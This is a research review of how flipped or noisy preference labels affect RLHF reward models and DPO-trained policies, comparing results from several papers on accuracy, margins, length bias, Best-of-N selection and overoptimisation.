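### Flip tests since 2025

Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% and 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward, the last of which its makers had filtered strictly for quality. They report the accuracies directly, so readers need no assumptions to interpret them. For HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, they tested the reward models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, but for Skywork-Reward they give only the RewardBench result.

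*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) similarly tests DPO, which uses no separate reward model. The trained language model still implies a reward for each response, which is how much training has raised that response's probability. The paper fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on HH-RLHF and measured how often this implied reward was higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

| Training data | Test pairs | Accuracy at 0%, 20% and 40% flips | Above-chance accuracy kept at 20% | Kept at 40% |
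|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | same dataset | 68.1%, 66.5%, 60.0% | 91% | 55% |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5%, 65.8%, 64.4% | 95% | 87% |
| UltraFeedback | same dataset | 72.6%, 67.3%, 62.6% | 76% | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8%, 70.2%, 66.5% | 93% | 76% |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9%, 69.4%, 60.6% | 57% | 31% |
| HH-RLHF, with DPO | same dataset | 63.3%, 62.9%, 57.0% | 97% | 53% |

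The HH-RLHF results support the claim that reward models tolerate random flips in up to 20% of labels, but not in up to 40%. At 40%, the models kept only a little over half of their above-chance accuracy on the dataset's own test pairs. In the DPO test, accuracy was 62.3% with 10% of labels flipped, 62.9% with 20% and 58.5% with 30%, so the decline came late and fairly suddenly. The slight rise between 10% and 20% suggests that differences of half a point may just be variation between training runs.

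Skywork-Reward is the clearest exception. Its reward model lost 43% of its above-chance accuracy at a flip rate of only 20%. The dataset had the highest clean score but lost the most accuracy, both in points and in proportion, which contradicts Shen and colleagues' suggestion that better datasets tolerate more label noise. Random flips may have removed the advantage gained from careful filtering. The result comes from one dataset and one size of model, so it is a counterexample to the general claim but doesn't show that better datasets tolerate less noise as a rule.

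Two other papers suggest that damage grows quickly as the share of flipped labels rises from 20% to 40%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) trained reward models from Llama-3.2-3B and compared the responses produced using them with those of the supervised fine-tuned starting model. The win rate was 80.0% without added flips, 78.3% with 20% flipped and 69.7% with 40% flipped. On another dataset, the win rates were 79.4%, 76.4% and 69.1%. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the starting model, so flipping 40% of labels removed about a third of the gain on both datasets.

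The same paper also tested the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which had restored performance almost completely in Chowdhury's film-review experiment. Averaged over the two datasets and three flip rates, the win rate was 75.7% with the correction and 75.5% without it. The correction may have made little difference because these datasets already contained errors that may not be uniform.

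*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* trained Google's small Gemma-2B model on 40,000 labels from Unified-Feedback, a mixed dataset, after flipping 10 to 40% of them. At 40% flips, the paper's own method improved on plain Bradley-Terry training by up to 16.7% and roughly matched plain training at 10 to 20% flips. Plain training must therefore have lost a good deal of accuracy between those levels and 40%.

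Afsharrad and colleagues built the largest reward model in these tests, with 8 billion parameters, from Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on HelpSteer2, a dataset of fewer than 10,000 pairs labelled on a seven-step scale, and replaced a share of the labels with random ones instead of flipping them. Random labels favour neither response on average, so replacing 50% of the labels halves the better response's average lead, as flipping 25% would.

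| Labels replaced | Flip rate with the same effect on the average lead | RewardBench accuracy | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 100% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 89% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 75% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 65% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 9% |

This decline is steadier than the one on HH-RLHF, with no flat stretch at the start. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the model at 25% replacement as matching the clean baseline. This description fits their results on another benchmark, RM-Bench (65.5% against 65.4%), better than their results on RewardBench. Their loss function uses the strength of each preference, so the numbers may not carry over to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

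The average conceals large differences between categories. With 75% of labels replaced, accuracy on Chat fell from 94.1% to 87.2%, which left 84% of its above-chance accuracy. On Chat Hard it fell from 72.8% to 54.8%, which left 21%. A benchmark with many easy pairs can therefore make a reward model look tolerant of random labels when it has lost most of its ability on hard pairs. Single-category figures need caution, though, because on Reasoning the model trained entirely on random labels scored 66.8%, higher than the 61.9% scored by the model trained with half the labels intact.

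### Graded noise and an alternative to Bradley-Terry

A different training objective might be less affected by the same label errors. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compared Bradley-Terry training with a simple classifier across more than 12,000 runs. The runs varied the model that wrote the responses (six models), the dataset (Anthropic's helpful and harmless data), the noise level (six levels), the number of labels, the way of choosing pairs, the type of reward model and the random seed.

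They needed to know the correct label for every pair, so they replaced human annotators with an existing reward model, which they treated as the truth. This "golden" reward model scored each response, and the simulated annotator then picked the better one with probability

σ(β × Δr)

Here Δr is the gap between the two golden scores and β sets the quality of annotation. At β = 0 every label is random, and the labels approach perfect accuracy as β grows. Six values of β between 0.5 and 10 gave error rates from about 38% down to 5%. The chance of an error depends on how hard the pair is to judge, so the experiment doesn't test uniform random flips. Sun and colleagues chose this design as a more realistic model of human error.

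The classifier trains on individual responses instead of pairs. In the egg example, Bradley-Terry training uses the pair to teach the model to score A higher than B. The classifier gets two separate examples, answer A marked "won" and answer B marked "lost", and learns to predict whether a response is a winner. The log-odds of its prediction serve as the reward.

Sun and colleagues tested reward models using Best-of-N with N = 500. For each of about 2,300 test prompts per dataset, they recorded the golden score of the response that the reward model rated highest out of 500. This is more demanding than pairwise accuracy because the reward model has to be accurate on the very best responses, not only on typical pairs.

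Bradley-Terry training gave better picks than the classifier when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and picks at least as good at error rates up to 14%. Both got worse as errors increased, but the classifier declined less and was generally ahead at error rates between 28% and 38%. The order must change somewhere between 14% and 28%, a range the experiment did not test.

The formula in Sun and colleagues' experiment, σ(β × Δr), is the Bradley-Terry model with every true score multiplied by β. The labels therefore fit the model's assumption at every noise level, so a mismatch between the two can't explain why Bradley-Terry training lost more accuracy. Uniform flips would cause a mismatch, because the margins would no longer add up. The more likely cause is that 40,000 labels contain less information when many of them are close to coin tosses.

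Sun and colleagues offer an explanation they arrived at after seeing the results. Whether a response wins depends partly on the response it is compared with, and a Bradley-Terry model is trained to predict the outcome of each comparison. The classifier is trained to predict only a response's average chance of winning, which varies less from example to example. They argue that when labels are noisy, the benefit of this easier target outweighs the loss of information. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause from other differences between the methods.

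The experiments were also smaller in scale than the number of runs may suggest. The models with up to 8 billion parameters only wrote the responses. The reward models were much smaller, either a three-layer network or a set of decision trees, and their input was a fixed numerical summary that Gemma-2B produced for each response. A single run took less than half an hour on one processor core. These experiments did not test whether the classifier would also beat Bradley-Terry when training adjusts a whole language model.

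### What seems to govern tolerance

One possible explanation is redundancy, meaning that a dataset has more labels than the model needs. By the data-cost formula, close pairs with a 30% flip rate carry as much information as about 16% as many clean labels. Shen and colleagues found that reward models need only 10 to 25% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, depending on the model, to get 95% of the accuracy they reach with the full dataset, but at least half of the pairs in SafeRLHF. If lost information were the only effect of the flips, HH-RLHF should have kept about 95% of its accuracy at a 30% flip rate, and SafeRLHF should have lost more.

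Three of the four models kept a smaller share of their accuracy on HH-RLHF than on SafeRLHF. Flipping labels evidently did more harm than removing them would have. One possible reason is that a large network can memorise individual wrong labels, which can't happen if those labels are removed. Another is that random flips reduce the effective amount of data more for clear-cut pairs than for close ones.

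Extra labels probably still help within a given dataset. Sun and colleagues varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000, with about 30% of them wrong, and their classifier improved more consistently with additional labels than Bradley-Terry training did. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained on 300,000 labels, 33.6% of them changed by simulated Bradley-Terry noise. The results still followed the growth curve that its theory predicts for reward optimisation, though a little less closely than without noise. The paper hypothesises that more samples would let the noise average out.

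The similarity of the two responses is a better-supported explanation. HH-RLHF contains many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, and models trained on it lost more accuracy in most of Shen and colleagues' tests. But LMSYS also has more similar pairs than dissimilar ones, and models trained on it kept their accuracy as well as those trained on UltraFeedback. When Shen and colleagues trained only on dissimilar pairs, keeping the number of pairs fixed, only the smallest model clearly benefited, and they ran that test without added flips.

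Sun and colleagues tested the effect of similarity more directly. For each prompt, they took ten responses and paired either the two in the middle of the golden ranking or the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to improve the golden score at all, while those trained on the best and worst were useful. Two randomly chosen responses were on average about as close as the middle pairs, so ordinary datasets may be more like the middle pairs. The middle pairs also received more wrong labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similarity from that of the higher error rate.

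Comparing responses to different prompts reduced the problem. This gave annotators pairs that differed more in quality, and it helped most when responses to the same prompt were similar. A developer could use this method without knowing which labels are wrong, though human annotators may find it strange to compare answers to unrelated prompts.

A model's earlier training may matter too. Llama2-7B-Chat kept 92.7% of its accuracy on HH-RLHF, against 78.9% for Llama2-7B. Shen and colleagues mention that Meta had already used part of HH-RLHF to fine-tune the Chat version, so its tolerance of flipped labels on that dataset may come from having memorized some of the original ones. The two models were closer on the other three datasets, and the Chat version kept slightly less of its accuracy on LMSYS.

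Evidence on whether larger reward models withstand flipped labels better is weak and contradictory. Shen and colleagues found that TinyLlama kept at least as large a share of its accuracy as the bigger Llama2-7B on every dataset, though this measure favours models that start from a lower accuracy. But Wu found that margins held up better in a 2-billion-parameter model than in a much smaller one of a different design. Zhang and colleagues tried reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, but only on the original labels. No published test with flipped labels appears to use a reward model above 8 billion parameters. When Shen and colleagues wrote in 2024, models near the top of RewardBench's leaderboard had up to 340 billion.

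## What do random flips damage that accuracy does not show?

Pairwise accuracy does not measure how far apart two scores are, and two models with the same accuracy can rank different pairs correctly. Random flips can also harm Best-of-N and reinforcement learning more than one would expect from the accuracy figures.

### Accuracy, margins and changed rankings

In the flip experiment on HH-RLHF, Wu tracked accuracy and margins for two reward models: DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters and comes from a family built to classify text, and Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion and comes from a family built to generate it. Wu reports how much accuracy DeBERTa lost at each flip rate but not the accuracy itself. At a 50% flip rate, it lost 17.4 points and fell to chance, so the model trained without flips must have ranked about 67% of the test pairs correctly. Subtracting the reported losses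 from 67% gives its approximate accuracy at the other flip rates.

| Flip rate | Accuracy lost | Implied accuracy | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 67.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 66.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 64.9% | 86% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 62.9% | 74% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 50.0% | 0% |

Wu calls the drop in accuracy with 10% of labels flipped too small to trigger a quality audit. At 30% the drop still looks modest, but the model has lost a quarter of what it had learned from the labels.

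The margins shrank much sooner than accuracy fell. Wu fitted an S-shaped curve to the mean margin on the test pairs and estimated that the margin halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The log-odds formula makes some shrinkage unavoidable, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* confirmed this shrinkage in a simulation with a single pair. The true preference was unanimous, but the predicted probability settled near 80% at a 20% flip rate and near 60% at 40%.

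The same formula predicts that a pair with a very small margin loses half of it at a flip rate of 25%, and a pair with a margin of 3 at about 15%. DeBERTa's margin halved at 16.3%, within that range, but Gemma's halved at 32.6%. At that flip rate, a model that fitted the label proportions exactly would have kept at most 35% of its margin. One possible reason for the gap is that Wu's single pass through the data was too short for Gemma's margins to reach full size even on clean labels. Gemma's figure is also imprecise, since Wu tested no flip rate between 30% and 50%. Wu suggests that larger models may withstand more flips, but DeBERTa and Gemma differ in both size and design, so comparing them can't separate the effects of size and design.

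A smaller margin is not harmful in itself. If flips halved every score, Best-of-N would still pick the same responses. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive, because the developer usually maximises

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

where β sets how strongly training penalises drifting away from the starting model. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the language model would change less than intended. A developer who notices can correct this by lowering β. Wu's description of the halving as a loss of half the "reward signal" therefore overstates the damage, except where the order of the scores changes as well.

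Random flips change how a model ranks pairs more than the drop in accuracy shows. At a flip rate of 10%, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean model, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. At 30%, the model reordered 20.4% of pairs, about 12.5% for the worse and 8% for the better. The flips did not cause all of these changes, since two models trained on the same clean labels with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs.

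At a 50% flip rate, the labels carry no information, so a model trained on them should disagree with the clean model on half of the pairs. The two models disagreed on 43.7%. They therefore had something in common that did not come from the labels, and length is a likely candidate.

Statistical tests can detect the damage at low flip rates. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which two models differ, and checks whether changes for the worse outnumber changes for the better by more than chance would explain. With 8,552 test pairs, a 10% flip rate gives about 520 changes for the worse and 445 for the better, which is close to the limit of what the test can detect. In 25 comparisons between a clean and a corrupted model, the test found a significant difference 64% of the time at 10% flips and every time from 20% upwards. A second test, which compares groups of five models, detected the damage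 at every flip rate. Both tests need a reward model trained on clean labels for comparison, so they can't help a developer who has only the corrupted labels.

### Why scores can drift towards length

Wu computed 13 surface features, such as word count and the number of list items, for all 17,104 test responses and correlated them with the reward scores. The correlation between a response's length in characters and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 at flip rates of 10% and 20%, and 0.29 at 30%. Length therefore accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores with the original labels and about 8% at the 30% flip rate, based on the squared correlations.

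Uniform flips occur at the same rate regardless of answer length, yet they increase the role of length in the model's scores. Shrinking every score by the same factor would not change the correlation between score and length. That correlation can rise only if flips weaken whatever else the model had learned more than they weaken the effect of length.

The amount of data behind each feature may explain this. Nearly every preference pair contains a longer and a shorter response, so nearly all the labels in a dataset of 160,800 pairs help the model learn how much annotators value length. Very few pairs depend on whether a response gives the right time for boiling an egg. If a feature appears in 400 pairs and the response that has it wins 55% of the time, the model has just enough data to detect the preference with clean labels. At a flip rate of 30%, it would need about 2,500 pairs. An equally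 weak preference for length would still be easy to detect. Random flips therefore remove the rarer and subtler features first, and the model depends more on the few that remain.

If the test labels share the annotators' preference for longer responses, reward models' reliance on length may also explain part of accuracy's apparent stability, as Wu suggests.

Wu reports that the correlation between score and response length grows from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 at a flip rate of 50%, but this compares two different statistics. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order. The Pearson correlation at 50% was 0.15, about the same as for the clean model. Wu attributes the drop to scores bunching near zero, but shrinking all scores equally would leave a Pearson correlation unchanged, so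 the relationship must also have become less linear. The Spearman correlation does show that a model trained on random labels tends to score long responses higher. The model can't have learned this from labels that carry no information, so the tendency probably comes from the pretrained model or from how its network handles long inputs.

Random noise does not always have this effect. *PaTaRM* (2025) tested a generative reward model, which reasons in text before it gives a score, and found that its peak performance was higher with 10 to 20% of labels flipped than with none. The paper's explanation is the opposite of Wu's. It proposes that without noise the model settles early on superficial patterns, and that a little noise disrupts them. A small gain isn't strong evidence for this, because peak performance is the best result reached during training and chance can raise it. The paper did not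 find the same benefit for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which fell to random performance at a 50% flip rate. The generative model did better at that rate, but the labels carried no information, so whatever it still ranked correctly came from its earlier training.

### What Best-of-N loses

Wu also tested how well the corrupted reward models choose responses. For each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF, the language model Gemma-3n-E4B generated 64 responses. Each reward model picked its highest-scoring response out of the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored each choice. When that model also did the picking, the score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate increased, and at 50% it was effectively zero, so choosing with the reward model was no better than choosing at random.

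The highest score each corrupted model gave rose steadily with N, the number of responses it scored, even at a 50% flip rate. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. Adding responses to a set can't lower its highest score. Even if a model drew its scores at random from a bell curve, its highest score out of 64 would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A rising score therefore shows that the developer sampled more responses but not that the responses improved, even when the reward model is good.

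The expected loss in Best-of-N follows from accuracy under a simple assumption. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. Then Best-of-N delivers a share ρ of the gain that a perfect reward model would deliver, and the chance of ranking two random responses correctly is

½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

An accuracy of 66.7% corresponds to a ρ of 0.5 and an accuracy of 58% to a ρ of 0.25, so a fall of less than nine points in accuracy halves the Best-of-N gain. On this calculation, DeBERTa would keep 95% of its gain at a 10% flip rate and 76% at 30%, almost exactly the share of its above-chance accuracy that it keeps. Above-chance accuracy is therefore a far better guide than raw accuracy to how useful a reward model will be for selection.

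The judge model in Wu's test is weak. It was trained on the same HH-RLHF labels as the models it judged, and it agrees with only about two thirds of the test labels. Because a clean model scored the clean model's choices, the gain of 0.335 measures agreement more than quality. Wu also did not run reinforcement learning, which can amplify a reward model's flaws.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses and to score the final results. They trained much smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on these labels, either unchanged or with 25% of them flipped. Because the same model produced the labels and scored the results, they knew exactly which labels were wrong. They then used the small models for Best-of-N, with up to 12,500 responses per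 prompt, and for reinforcement learning.

Overoptimisation occurs when the small reward model's score keeps rising while the judge's score rises at first and then falls. With 25% wrong labels, reinforcement learning against a single reward model with 44 million parameters led to overoptimisation unless the penalty for moving away from the starting model was as high as 0.2, which held back improvement considerably. Combining five reward models, trained on the same data and wrong labels but with different random seeds, worked better. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or reducing the score when the five disagreed, prevented overoptimisation with a penalty of only 0.01 for moving away from the starting model.

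Combining models helped more when the labels were noisy. In Best-of-N, it improved on the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The five models had seen the same wrong labels, so combining them would not have helped if they had all learned the same errors. Much of the harm must therefore have come from errors that varied with the seed. Averaging the five scores was not enough to prevent overoptimisation in Best-of-N with noisy labels, presumably because one model that greatly overrates a response can still raise the average.

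### Policies trained on noisy labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much wrong labels harm the policy itself, meaning the language model trained on the preferences. They used DPO to train T5-Large, an older Google model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to reply helpfully in dialogues from Anthropic's data.

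For each task, the researchers trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. T5-Large wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. A simulated annotator labelled each pair, with an error rate between 5% and 50%. They measured success by win rate, the share of test prompts on which the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's, and repeated each experiment five to ten times.

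The annotator made errors in one of three ways:

- Random noise flips each correct label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks the better response with probability σ(Δ/γ), where Δ is the difference between the two true scores and a larger γ means more errors.
- Gaussian noise adds a random number from a bell curve to each response's true score and then picks the higher total.

The 30-point drop in win rate mentioned in the paper's abstract occurs only above a noise rate of 40%, where each 10-point increase in noise lowers the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Below 30%, the same increase lowers it by less than 10 points. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained policy still beat the starting model more than half of the time, and training made the model worse only at 50%.

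All three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on the rate rather than the kind. Their experiment supports this only for the kinds they tested. Stochastic and Gaussian noise are both difficulty-dependent, and the study did not include directional errors, such as always preferring the longer summary. It also tested each kind separately, although real datasets probably mix them.

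The kind of noise did matter when Gao and colleagues tried to repair the damage. They dropped pairs in which the estimated probability of the preferred response, σ(Δ), fell below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the data but consistently improved the policy when the noise was stochastic or Gaussian, because the discarded pairs contained most of the errors. It did not help against random noise, because filtering left the share of wrong labels unchanged. The method also required the true scores, which a developer does not have. A stronger penalty for leaving the starting model and a higher dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training) are common ways to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, but they did not reduce the harm and sometimes added to it.

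### Why both sets of results can be right

As random flips increase, accuracy and win rate both fall slowly at first and then steeply. In Wu's results, the first 30 percentage points of flips lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and the next 20 lowered it by 12.9. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern for win rate. This explains most of the apparent conflict between two claims, that reward models tolerate random flips in 30 to 40% of labels and that 10 points of noise can lower win rate by 30 points. The claims describe different parts of the curve.

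The formula for how much extra data random flips require explains the curve's shape. A label on a close pair is worth about 16% of a clean label at a flip rate of 30%, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%. A model with far more data than it needs can lose most of that value before its performance falls noticeably. If Gao and colleagues used four pairs for every training prompt in the dialogue dataset, they had about 640,000 pairs. Even at a 45% flip rate, these would be worth about 6,400 clean labels, which may be why training still helped. With a smaller dataset, performance would start to fall steeply at a lower flip rate.

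Accuracy and win rate are also on different scales. A reward model's clean accuracy on HH-RLHF is about 67%, which is 17 points above chance. A policy that beats its starting model on 85% of prompts is 35 points above an even win rate. Losing 9 points of accuracy would therefore remove about half of the benefit of training for the reward model, as would losing 18 points of win rate for the policy.

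More recent tests fit this account at low and moderate flip rates. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* trained policies with DPO on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on TL;DR. GPT-5 compared the policies' responses with those of the starting model.

| Policy | Dataset | Win rate at 0%, 20% and 40% flips | Gain above 50% kept at 20% | Kept at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
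| Llama-3.2-3B | HH-RLHF | 85.4%, 80.4%, 69.8% | 86% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | 72.2%, 64.6%, 56.1% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | HH-RLHF | 75.4%, 68.2%, 58.2% | 72% | 32% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | TL;DR | 73.9%, 65.4%, 54.5% | 64% | 19% |

Each 10-point increase in the flip rate lowered the win rate by 2.5 to 4.3 points between flip rates of 0% and 20%, and by 4.3 to 5.5 points between 20% and 40%. These losses are within the limit of 10 points that Gao and colleagues report for noise rates below 30%. The paper did not test flip rates above 40%, where Gao and colleagues found the steepest losses. But even these moderate declines removed more than two thirds of the policy's gain at a 40% flip rate in three of the four cases.

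### Where policies lose more than reward models

Different units and flip rates don't account for the whole gap. When the Llama reward model chose the best of 20 responses in the same paper, it kept about two thirds of its gain at a 40% flip rate, while DPO kept 56% on HH-RLHF and 27% on TL;DR. The Qwen results were less regular. The reward model kept 42% of its gain on TL;DR, against 19% with DPO, but on HH-RLHF its win rate fell from 63.4% to 43.9%, worse than making no selection. Choosing at random from 20 responses should do no harm in itself, but the win rate was measured against the starting model's default response. If that response is usually better than the model's average sample, even random choice would score below 50%.

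Kong, Xu and colleagues report a wider gap in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*. They trained Llama2-7B on about 12,000 pairs from Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF, with 10 to 40% of the labels randomly flipped.

| Flip rate | Reward model, accuracy on test pairs | DPO policy, win rate against the preferred test responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.6% | 92.5% |
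| 20% | 92.7% | 82.6% |
| 30% | 90.2% | 68.5% |
| 40% | 86.3% | 53.2% |

The paper calls both columns "reward accuracy" and labels the reward-model column "PPO", after a common reinforcement learning algorithm. That column measures only how often the reward model scored the preferred response higher, not how a policy trained on those scores would perform, so the table is not evidence that PPO withstands flips better than DPO. It does show that a reward model can have good accuracy at a flip rate where training directly on the same labels gives poor results.

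*The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) appears to contradict this, but the labels in its experiment barely influenced the policy. The experiment used DPO to train Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,240 pairs from Chatbot Arena and measured it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10. With the human labels, the model scored 6.72 without flips, 6.70 with 50% flipped and 6.58 with 75% flipped. The starting model had scored 6.75, so training on the clean labels had not helped. At a flip rate of 75%, most labels point the wrong way, and a policy that had learned anything from them should have become much worse.

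Their larger datasets gave a different result. On UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 prompts, DPO raised the score from 6.75 to 7.23 with the original labels. The score fell to 6.87 with only 5% of labels flipped, to 6.40 with 50% and to 5.93 with 75%. Flipping 5% of labels therefore removed three quarters of the gain, a far greater sensitivity to flips than any of the accuracy tests showed. Part of this drop may be measurement noise, because training on three quarters of the data with no flips gave a score of 7.42, higher than training on all of it.

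DPO may lose more because of how strongly it responds to wrong labels. The ordinary loss pushes hardest on labels that contradict the model's ranking, and once the model has learned something, many of those labels are wrong. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* proposes a loss that does the reverse:

−log[(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)]

Here *m* is the margin and *a* is a constant between 0 and 1, set according to how many labels the developer expects to be wrong. When *a* is zero, this is the ordinary loss. When *a* is larger, the model adjusts very little to labels it strongly disagrees with, in effect ignoring them. At a 40% flip rate, this loss raised the Llama policy's win rate from 69.8% to 85.6% on HH-RLHF and from 56.1% to 77.2% on TL;DR. Reward models gained less, rising from 69.7% to 72.6% on HH-RLHF and from 69.1% to 77.5% on TL;DR.

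These gains suggest that much of the damage to DPO policies comes from fitting wrong labels, which a different loss can limit, rather than from information lost to the flips. But the new loss also raised the policy's win rate on TL;DR from 72.2% to 86.3% without any added flips, so some of its advantage may come from limiting the effect of errors already in the original labels, or from a benefit unrelated to noise.

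## Does it matter whether errors fall on close calls or on clear-cut pairs?

Annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close calls, so flipping labels uniformly at random may give a poor estimate of the harm from real errors. Wu flipped labels only on close pairs or only on clear-cut ones, and found that flips on close pairs did far more harm. A simple calculation and other experiments on the same dataset suggest that flips on clear-cut pairs are worse. Wu's description of the method omits details that might explain the difference.

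### Wu's targeted flips

Wu retrained DeBERTa and Gemma, the two reward models from the random-flip experiment, after corrupting the HH-RLHF training labels in two further ways. A "hard swap" flipped the labels on the 30% of training pairs with the smallest reward margins, and an "easy swap" flipped those on the 30% with the largest, about 48,000 labels in each case.

The hard swap nearly destroyed what both models had learned, in accuracy as well as in margin, while the easy swap left most of it intact. For DeBERTa, Wu also reports how many test pairs each corrupted model ranked differently from the model trained on the original labels:

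| Labels flipped | Test pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|
| 30%, at random | 20.4% |
| 30%, largest margins | 23% |
| 30%, smallest margins | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 43.7% |

By this measure, reversing the close pairs did almost as much damage as making every label random. Reversing the easy pairs was just as structured, but it changed only slightly more rankings than random flips did. The result is therefore about close pairs in particular, whereas Wu concludes more broadly that structured corruption is far more damaging than uniform noise at the same rate.

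Wu targeted close pairs because of an experiment on language models acting as judges. The judges were more likely to accept a false statement about which response they had chosen when their preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak when the judge had picked the response that the human annotator rejected. A judge can disagree with an annotator on a clear-cut pair too, so this is only a rough measure of closeness.

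### Why flipping a whole group differs from flipping at random

Suppose that careful annotators choose the better response 55% of the time on close pairs and 95% of the time on clear-cut ones, which correspond to margins of 0.2 and 3. The share of labels that favour the better response then depends on how the experimenter flips them:

| Kind of pair | Original labels | 30% flipped at random | Every label in the group flipped |
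|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 55% | 52% | 45% |
| Clear-cut | 95% | 68% | 5% |

Random flips shrink the majority for both close calls and clear-cut pairs but reverse neither. In Wu's targeted conditions, the flip rate was 30% across the dataset but 100% within the chosen group, so the majority in that group reversed. The guarantee proved by Menon and colleagues does not apply there because it requires a flip rate below one half for every example.

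The hard swap is also a poor imitation of an unsure annotator. Someone who cannot tell two responses apart and guesses will be wrong half the time. To get every close pair wrong, they would have to know which response was better and choose the other.

The table also suggests that reversing a clear-cut group should have done more harm than reversing a close one, because it moves the better response's share by 90 points rather than 10.

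The training step leads to the same conclusion. For a pair with margin m, a correct label pushes the margin up with strength 1 − σ(m), and a swapped label pushes it down with strength σ(m). The difference between the two is always 1, however close the pair. Now suppose that the reward model scores a response by adding up weighted features. The push acts on the features in which the two responses differ, and those differences, multiplied by the current weights, add up to m. Flipping the label therefore changes training's support for the current weights by

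−m

Flipping a pair with a margin of 3 removes 30 times as much support as flipping one with a margin of 0.1. Flipping a pair that the model already ranks against its label, and so has a negative margin, adds support.

Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of the learning signal. This is true of correct labels, which push with a strength of 0.48 at a margin of 0.1 and only 0.05 at a margin of 3. But a swapped label pushes harder on the clear-cut pair (0.95) than on the close one (0.52). Fine-tuning a whole language model is more complicated than this calculation, which covers one training step with fixed features, but the calculation gives no reason to expect errors on close pairs to matter more.

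### Flips that improved a reward model

Two years earlier, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, had flipped labels on the same dataset and obtained a better reward model. They first trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order, and defined a pair's "preference strength" as its average margin across the ten models. The strength is large and positive when the models score the annotator's chosen response well above the rejected one, near zero when they score the two about equally, and negative when they score the rejected response higher. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength.

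In one pair with a strength close to zero, the user wanted help setting up an outdoor running routine. Both responses only asked a question, about the kind of running or the kind of program. In a pair with a strength of 9.16, the user wanted a singer's home address, and the annotator preferred the response that refused.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs to test whether a pair's strength is related to whether its label is correct. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels on the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% on pairs with a strength near zero, and 16.4% on the 500 pairs with the lowest strength.

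Wang and colleagues then sorted the training pairs by preference strength, divided them into tenths and trained a separate reward model on each. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two had an accuracy of about 50%. Models trained on the other six learned a good deal, although the strongest tenth did not produce the best model, perhaps because its pairs differ in obvious ways and the model learns only surface patterns from them. When the researchers flipped the labels in the lowest two tenths and retrained, accuracy improved. They concluded that most of these labels were wrong and became useful once reversed.

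Whether correcting suspect labels helped depended on the validation labels. Wang and colleagues trained on the full dataset and evaluated on three validation sets: one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs where the two matched. Ordinary training scored higher on the original labels than training that flipped or softened suspect labels. On the other two sets, its accuracy fluctuated, while the corrected versions' accuracy was steadier and higher overall. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary training had fitted errors shared by the original training and validation labels.

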